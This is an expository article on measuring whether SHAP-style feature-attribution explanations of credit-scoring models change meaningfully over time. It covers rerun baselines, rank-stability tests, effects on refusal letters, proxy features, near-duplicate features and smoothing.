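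An explanation could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. The model gave one German loan applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk, but no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The applicant's credit history ranked from 3rd to 11th. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs. A lender could report the range of ranks for each applicant's features, and rerun the explanation with more background rows when no feature is stable.

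For a decision tree, condensing the background data with K-Means gave explanations that were steady across reruns but far from those computed with the full training data. The same happened with the other types of model on Give Me Some Credit, where 78 to 90 percent of the top-three lists differed from the full-data lists. The K-Means explanations were on average three to eight times as far from the full-data ones, in L2 distance, as explanations from random backgrounds. Some of the neural-network results may also reflect small differences in the models' outputs between runs, but the decision-tree results do not. A lender that switched to K-Means would get a narrow rerun baseline, but its explanations would be no closer to the full-data ones.

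### How far down a ranking to trust

If only the first few ranks are reliable, the lender can limit its comparison to those. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explanation 50 times and estimated the distribution of every feature's attribution. For two features with distributions *p* and *q*, they measure separation as

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

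which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9.

For normal distributions with equal spread, a separation of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. By the order-change formula, two runs would then disagree on the order about 6 percent of the time, so the threshold is fairly strict. Conti and colleagues say the right value depends on how the explanation will be used.

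If an explanation is 3-stable but not 4-stable, the fourth feature overlaps with at least one of the top three. The definition therefore ensures that the order of the top three is reliable, but a lower-ranked feature may belong among them. A lender that wants to give three stable reasons should also check that each is separated from every feature below the top three.

Conti and colleagues found that SHAP was generally more stable than two other explanation methods, LIME and DiCE. On two of the four datasets, SHAP's attributions hardly varied between runs, so the separation was 1 throughout. They point out that a method that returns the same wrong numbers every time would also get a perfect score. Their reruns kept the model fixed, so a high *k* does not show that the ranking would remain stable if the model were retrained.

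*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* presents a test that verifies the top ranks in order. It guarantees that the probability of any verified rank being wrong is at most a chosen level, such as 5 percent. The test first compares the leading feature with every feature below it. If the lead over all of them is significant, the test verifies that rank and does the same for the second feature, continuing until a comparison fails. In trials on five datasets, with 30 cases each and 50 runs per case, the error rate never exceeded the chosen level.

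The test often verifies few ranks. On the German credit data, at the 5 percent level, it failed to verify even the top feature in more than a quarter of cases. The median number of verified ranks was one, rising to two when the permitted error was 20 percent. A second version of the test checks only whether the top features belong in the top group, regardless of order, which may be enough for a list of reasons.

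The lender can use the first version at both dates. Suppose it verifies income as the leading feature in January and debt in June, each at the 5 percent level. If their order had not changed, one of the two results would be false, and the lender would get that false result at most 5 percent of the time. The lender also learns which features swapped, which it could not learn from a low tau alone. But the 5 percent limit covers only sampling error in the explanations. To rule out ordinary variation from retraining, the lender still needs the retrained models from its baseline.

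### Comparing with a fixed date and the previous one

A lender that compares each month's ranking only with the previous month's can miss a large change that happens gradually. A tau of 0.90 means 5 percent of feature pairs changed order. If different pairs change order every month, half of all pairs will have reversed after ten months, and tau between the first and last rankings will be 0. If the changes are random, so that some pairs return to their original order, tau will be about 0.35.

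Cosine similarity can hide a gradual change in the same way. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of 11.5 degrees. Seven such monthly steps in the same direction add up to 80 degrees, so the cosine with the starting date falls to about 0.17. If the steps were in unrelated directions, it would be about 0.87. The month-to-month cosines are the same in both cases, so only a comparison with the starting date can distinguish them.

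Comparing only with a fixed reference date can also hide changes. After a large change in March, every later score against January stays low, and a new change in May may be hard to see. The two comparisons together show when a change happened and whether it lasted.

| Score against the previous month | Score against January | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Always within the baseline | Falls month after month | A gradual change |
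| Low once, then normal | Falls once and stays low | A sudden, lasting change |
| Low twice in a row, then normal | Falls once and recovers | A problem in one month, such as a faulty batch of data |
| Always within the baseline | Always within the baseline | No change larger than the noise |

The average of the January reruns is a steadier reference than a single run, whose errors would affect every later comparison. The lender should then build the baseline the same way, by comparing each January run with the average of the others, because a single run resembles an average more closely than it resembles another single run.

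When the lender deliberately changes its model, it can set a new reference date and build a baseline for the new model. It should also keep the old reference. Otherwise a series of approved updates, each scoring well against the one before, could lead to explanations that have little in common with the original ones.

*Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* proposes an index that compares each sudden change with earlier ones, and tests it on simulated time series. This could help a lender whose explanations normally vary with the season. But if the history already contains unstable months, further instability will look normal, so the lender should also keep a baseline from reruns in which it knows nothing real changed.

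## When a score misleads about practical change

When a score falls below the rerun baseline, the lender knows that its explanations have changed by more than noise, but not whether the change matters to the people who use them. Tau and cosine similarity can both fall sharply even if every refusal letter would stay the same. They can also both equal 1 when every letter would change.

### Changes that matter to users

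A change in the explanations is practical if it would lead someone to act differently. For a refused applicant, the clearest case is a different main reason in the refusal letter. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, US lenders must include every principal reason in the letter, even if the applicant may not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) also covers these notices, but the CFPB has archived it.) If a lender's letters give four reasons, a factor's rise from fifth to fourth place changes the letter, but a larger rise from ninth to fifth does not.

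The lender can measure this directly by working out which reasons January's and June's models would give the same applicants and counting how many letters differ. It must select the reasons in the same way both times, because a different method can change the main reason even when the model is the same. The CFPB accepts comparing an applicant with either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed. The applicant from the first example earns 30 thousand and owes 18 thousand. Compared with all applicants, debt gets −24 points and income −20, so debt is the main reason. If those who only just passed earn 39 thousand and owe 13 thousand on average, comparing the applicant with them gives income −18 and debt −15, which makes income the main reason.

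Applicants also need to know what to change. Suppose someone is 10 points short under January's model, which adds 2 points per thousand of income. Earning 5 thousand more would close the gap. If June's model adds 1 point per thousand, the same raise adds only 5 points. Meyer and colleagues described this kind of problem, in which an applicant's higher salary no longer helped much.

A feature's effect can even reverse. If short tenure lowered an applicant's score in January's model and long tenure lowers it in June's, applicants need opposite advice. The letter may not reveal the reversal, because the CFPB lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant. Unsigned attributions would not reveal it either.

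A compliance officer may care most about whether a protected attribute, or a proxy for one, has gained weight. Suppose the shares of income, debt, age, tenure and region go from (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.13, 0.02) to (0.38, 0.28, 0.13, 0.12, 0.09). Region's share has more than quadrupled, but tau is 1 because the ranking is unchanged, and cosine similarity is 0.99. If region is a proxy for ethnicity, this could be the most important change in the model.

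### When every attribution shrinks

If every attribution falls tenfold, tau and cosine similarity both stay at 1, because neither depends on the length of the vectors. The practical effect can still be drastic. Suppose June's linear model has weights a tenth as large as January's and the average score is still 600. Differences between applicants' scores shrink to a tenth of their former size, so an applicant who scored 570 in January now scores 597. If the pass mark stays at 580, this applicant now passes, and so does everyone who would have scored at least 400 in January.

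The same tenfold fall can also be harmless. If the lender moves the pass mark from 580 to 598, the same people pass. The applicant is now 1 point short instead of 10, but each thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.3 points instead of 3, so paying off about 3.3 thousand would close the gap in either month.

To notice such a change, the lender should record the total importance, in score points, before scaling the vector to add up to one, and then compare that total with the distance between typical scores and the pass mark.

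### Averages that hide opposite changes

Suppose half the applicants are under 40 and half are older. In January, income and debt have attributions of (0.6, 0.2) for each younger applicant and (0.2, 0.6) for each older one. By June, the two groups have swapped values. The average attributions are (0.4, 0.4) in both months, so their cosine similarity is 1. Tau-b is undefined with only these two features because they tie, but it is also 1 if the model has a third, less important feature that stays the same.

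Even so, every applicant's main reason has changed. Comparing each applicant's January and June vectors for income and debt gives a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a tau of −1. The lender cannot make this comparison if it explains only each month's new applications.

One option is to compare the whole distribution of explanations instead of its average. *Explanation Shift* does this by training a classifier to distinguish two periods by their attribution vectors.

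In one of the paper's experiments, a fixed model predicted the product of two inputs. The new data raised the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.2 but left each input's own distribution unchanged. Separate tests on the two inputs detected no shift (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on their SHAP values gave p-values below 10<sup>−147</sup>. With 50,000 cases in each sample, such a tiny p-value shows that the shift was real but doesn't measure its size. In another experiment, the distribution of an unused input shifted, and the SHAP values correctly showed no change.

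The classifier can also help locate a change. In the paper, a model trained on 2014 Californian data to predict long commutes was applied to 2018 data from other places. The explanations differed most for Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

This test would miss the exchange between younger and older applicants. In both months, half the vectors are (0.6, 0.2) and half are (0.2, 0.6), so no classifier could tell the two distributions apart. The test could detect a change from (0.4, 0.4) for everyone in January to an even mixture of (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) in June, but only with a suitable classifier, such as a small decision tree, which would separate the months perfectly. *Explanation Shift* uses linear classifiers, which would have an AUC of exactly 0.5 because, along any straight line, the two June vectors lie equally far from January's on opposite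 sides.

The paper also acknowledges that its method cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to real outcomes.

### Checks by group

Calculating the scores separately for younger and older applicants solves the problem in the example. Each group has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a tau of −1. The lender doesn't need the same individuals at both dates, but it does need to choose the right groups. A split by region would miss the change if both age groups were equally common in every region. Smaller groups also have noisier averages, so each needs its own rerun baseline.

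A model's explanations can stay stable while its treatment of groups changes. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) trained a model on COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They altered the age and race data without retraining the model, and measured how often it flagged people who did not reoffend.

| Group | Before | Mild disturbance | Strong disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
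| Protected group | 37.84% | 44.50% | 70.39% |
| Privileged group | 10.17% | 13.23% | 36.17% |

Zafar and colleagues report that the SHAP explanations remained largely stable. Age was outside the top five features both before and after the disturbance. They measured stability by top-k overlap and by how many features kept their exact rank, but tau and cosine similarity would have the same general problem. The model had not changed, so it could keep relying on the same features while making many more mistakes.

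The experiment is weaker evidence that the harm fell mainly on the protected group. Under the strong disturbance, the gap between the groups widened from 28 to 34 percentage points, but the privileged group's rate more than tripled, while the protected group's did not quite double. Zafar and colleagues also did not compare SHAP values within each group, so it is unclear whether doing so would have revealed the problem.

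Calculating the error rates that did reveal it requires knowing what happened to the people the model flagged. A lender rarely has this information, because it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. It can at least monitor refusal rates by group, which it knows immediately.

Zafar and colleagues propose combining several warning signals, including the predictions' confidence and a decision tree that imitates the model. Their system raised an alert in all 22 main tests, but the data had shifted in all of them, so the results don't show how often the system would raise false alarms.

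### Near-duplicate features that trade places

Both scores can also fall when users would notice no difference. Suppose a model has two near-duplicate features, monthly salary and annual salary, followed by debt and age. In January the model uses monthly salary, and the attributions are (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0.2). The retrained model uses annual salary instead, which gives (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Only debt and age contribute to the dot product, so

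$$\cos\theta=\frac{0.3^2+0.2^2}{0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2}=\frac{0.13}{0.38}\approx0.34$$

Five of the six pairs of features change order, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. These scores suggest a drastic change, but an applicant with a low salary would get the same reason and the same advice in both months. Once the lender merges the two salary features, the importance vector is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in both months and both scores are 1.

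The decision to merge two features depends on whether the people using the rankings would treat them as one. Income and the ratio of debt to income are often strongly correlated, but an applicant can improve the ratio by paying off debt, which leaves income unchanged. Region and income may be correlated too, and merging them would hide a shift of weight from income to region, which a compliance officer needs to see. The lender should therefore keep the unmerged attributions and report the scores with and without merging.

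Swapping one feature for a near-duplicate can still change the result for some people. A model that uses basic salary and one that uses total pay may give most applicants similar scores but differ on someone who earns mainly bonuses. The lender can find such people by checking where the two models' scores differ most.

### The Attribution Impossibility

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that correlated features can make such exchanges unavoidable. It considers three properties that a feature ranking might have:

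- A faithful ranking agrees with the attributions of the model it explains.
- A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

According to the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models in the class rank some pair of features in opposite orders. In the proof, one model gives salary a larger attribution than bonus and another does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one model.

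The argument therefore depends on whether such models exist, which the paper derives from symmetry. Swapping the two features must leave the distribution of the data unchanged, the type of model must have no built-in preference for either feature, and training must involve some randomness. Each order then has a probability of one half, and two independently trained models disagree on the order half the time. In the paper's experiment with XGBoost, 50 models trained with different seeds but without random sampling of rows or columns gave identical rankings.

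The paper's abstract is too broad in applying the result to correlated features in general, because correlated features can differ clearly in importance. In the Lending Club data of 32,581 loans, the paper found three pairs of features with correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, none of which had an unstable order. For example, the applicant's age was about three times as important as the length of their credit history.

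In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, two features changed order about half the time when their effects were equal, and not at all once their effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference of 0.2, the paper's results conflict, with one table giving a rate of 48 percent and another giving zero.

The paper's survey measured how common the problem is across 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models trained on each. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 datasets (68 percent), at least one such pair had an unstable order, meaning that more than 10 percent of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority.

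A dataset counts as unstable if it has one unstable pair, even if both features are trivial, so datasets with many features count more easily. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35 percent counted as unstable, compared with 93 percent of the rest. The paper calls the overall share of 68 percent a conservative lower bound because testing only 20 models often misses an unstable pair. But chance can also produce false positives. By the paper's calculation, a pair that truly disagrees with the majority in 5 percent of models has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold. With 30 such independent pairs, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 90 percent.

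A simulation of loan refusals comes closer to measuring practical change. It used 10,000 generated applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime pay, and three other features. Among the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2 percent could get a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. The most common exchange was between salary and bonus, which affected 10.8 percent of refused applicants. A refusal letter that gave the reason as "income" would not change with those exchanges. The paper does not report how many main reasons would still change if all five kinds of income were merged. Two successive models would also disagree less often than 25 models taken together.

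The paper proposes averaging the attributions of many retrained models, so that equally important features come out roughly tied. On a German credit dataset, averaging 25 models reduced the share of models that disagreed about one pair of features from 40 percent to zero. This is useful for monitoring because it separates lasting changes from random variation in training. It is less suitable for refusal letters, which must describe the factors that the lender's actual model scored, even if the other models relied on different ones.

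The paper argues that a discrimination audit based on one model is as unreliable as a coin toss when a proxy for a protected attribute is strongly correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance. This is true if the audit is meant to describe every model the training process might produce. But if the deployed model gives weight to a proxy such as region, its applicants are affected whether or not another random seed would have produced a model that didn't.

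### Adding copies of a feature on purpose

A lender can test how sensitive its scores are to duplicates by adding some deliberately, as *MCIR* does in its stress test.

In the lender's January vector, income has 0.40 of the total importance. Suppose the lender adds copies of income to the data, and the explanation method splits that 0.40 equally among income and its copies while the other features keep their shares. The table compares the five original features before and after the copies are added.

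| Copies added | Importance of the original income feature | Tau | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

In every row, the model relies on income as much as before. If the lender adds the copies' attributions to the original's, both scores return to 1. In a real test, the lender would also retrain the model, so it should compare the result with its rerun baseline.

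*MCIR* proposes a different measure of importance. It divides the information that a feature adds beyond its most closely related neighbours by the information that the feature and those neighbours carry together. The paper reports that its clearest advantage over SHAP and other methods came in tests with added near-duplicates, while results on real data were mixed.

Unlike SHAP, the new measure scores a feature by the information it adds beyond the other features. A feature and its exact copy both score zero, because neither adds information beyond the other. If someone added a copy of income to the data in June, income would appear to lose all its importance. When comparing two dates, merging the duplicates is safer because it preserves their combined importance.

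### Stable rankings with falling fidelity

Explanations can also become less accurate while their rankings stay stable. Ozechi studied this with an Isolation Forest, a fraud detector that flags a transaction as unusual if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the others. Ozechi trained the detector on the earliest 60 percent of the transactions and divided the rest into four successive windows.

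Between 54 and 70 percent of the features, depending on the window, had a significantly different distribution than in the training period. Two tests detected no change in the relationship between the features and fraud, so the study could examine the effect of new inputs on explanations separately from concept drift.

Even so, the rankings in neighbouring windows correlated at 0.81 to 0.83. Ozechi then applied the fidelity test, replacing each transaction's top five features and calculating the relative change in the detector's score. In a second test, Ozechi retrained the detector on the data up to each window and checked whether the original detector's explanations still identified features that mattered to the new one.

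| Window | Score change, unchanged detector | Old explanations' effect on the retrained detector, relative to new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0349 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.0337 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.0327 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.0317 | 72% |

Fidelity fell by 9 percent from the first window to the last, while the rank correlations hardly changed. Four other detectors, each trained on a single window, also lost 3.5 to 10.7 percent of their fidelity over the same period.

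The old explanations were still useful. The features they identified moved the retrained detector's score 14 to 16 times as far as random features did, but only 72 to 77 percent as far as the features in the new explanations did. This gap did not widen over time, which suggests that the loss from reusing an old explanation was fairly constant. A lender that must give accurate reasons should therefore produce new explanations after every model update, even if its stability scores are high.

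Fidelity may also have fallen because the detector's attributions spread over more features, which lowered the top five features' share of importance from about 18 to 17 percent. Replacing five features would then move the score less, even if the explanations were as accurate as before. This could account for much of the 9 percent fall, but not for the gap between old and new explanations, because both were tested on the same detector.

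Ozechi's study covers one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method over four windows. Its rank correlations compare only neighbouring windows, while the 9 percent figure compares the first with the last, so the rankings may have changed more over the whole period than the correlations suggest. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct, also fell from 0.27 to 0.20, so ordinary performance monitoring would have given a warning in this case.

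### Smoothing raises the score

A lender can raise its stability score by smoothing its attributions. Suppose that in June it reports a weighted average, with 80 percent of the weight on January's vector and 20 percent on June's. The reported shares are then 0.38 for income and 0.32 for debt, and the other features also keep their January order. Tau rises from 0.60 to 1, and cosine similarity rises from 0.96 to 0.998. Smoothing does not change the model, and debt is still its most important feature, but the report now ranks income first.

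If the lender instead smooths the shares by averaging each month's vector with one that gives every feature 0.2, cosine similarity rises to 0.99, but tau stays at 0.60 because this does not change the order of features within either month. In the extreme case where every feature gets an equal share at both dates, cosine similarity is 1, although the explanation contains no information about the model.

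Some explanation methods include smoothing, such as SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over many slightly altered versions of a case. Meyer and colleagues retrained neural networks on a loan dataset after adding random noise to the training data. With SmoothGrad, an average of 94 percent of the top five features stayed in the top five with the same sign, compared with 55 percent for ordinary gradients. All five features and their signs stayed the same for 90 percent of cases with SmoothGrad and 1 percent without it.

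This is a large gain in stability, but Meyer and colleagues did not measure fidelity. SmoothGrad describes a model's average behaviour around a case, which changes less than its behaviour at a single point. The average may be a better explanation if the ordinary gradient mostly reflects small irregularities in the model, but it may be a worse one for an applicant close to a sharp threshold, where a small rise in income would change the decision.

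Averaging repeated estimates for the same model and date is safer than averaging over different months. If the errors are random, averaging repeated estimates brings the result closer to the value the method would give without them. Across months, the true values may differ. Smoothing the model, unlike smoothing its explanations, changes how the model responds. When Meyer and colleagues gave their networks a smoother activation function, the average change in the gradients fell from 0.122 to 0.070. The networks responded more similarly before and after the update, so the higher stability did not come only from how the explanations were reported.

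A fidelity test can help show whether smoothing has made an explanation more stable but less accurate. It has if replacing the smoothed explanation's top features changes the model's score less than replacing the unsmoothed explanation's top features.

### Checks to run beside the scores

The lender can run most of these checks with the models and attributions it has already saved.

| Check | What it can reveal |
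|---|---|
| Total importance in score points, before scaling | All attributions shrinking or growing together |
| Share of the same refused applicants who would get a different main reason | Opposite changes that cancel out in the average |
| Points gained from a fixed improvement, such as 5 thousand more income | Advice that no longer works |
| Correlation between each feature's values and its signed attributions | A feature whose effect has reversed |
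| Importance of each protected attribute and known proxy | Growing reliance on a feature too small to affect the scores |
| Both scores, and the refusal rate, for each group | Changes that affect some groups more than others |
| Both scores after merging near-duplicates | Exchanges that users would not notice |
| Effect of replacing the top features | Explanations that are out of date or too heavily smoothed |

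The correlation check works even when a feature's average signed attribution is close to zero. If longer tenure raises scores in January but lowers them in June, the correlation between tenure and its attribution changes from positive to negative. The check can miss a reversal that affects only some applicants, so the lender should also run it separately for each group of applicants.

These results need a rerun baseline too. If 12 percent of main reasons change between January and June, but 10 percent change between two versions of January's model, most of the January-to-June change may be noise. That noise still affects real letters. An applicant whose main reason depends on a random seed has a problem even if the lender's explanations are as stable as usual.

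The lender should start with the share of changed reasons, because it measures a consequence directly. If that share is low but both scores have fallen, the lender should merge near-duplicates and recalculate the scores. If the share is high even though both scores are close to 1, the lender should next compare the results by group. A protected attribute that gains weight needs its own investigation, even if few letters have changed.
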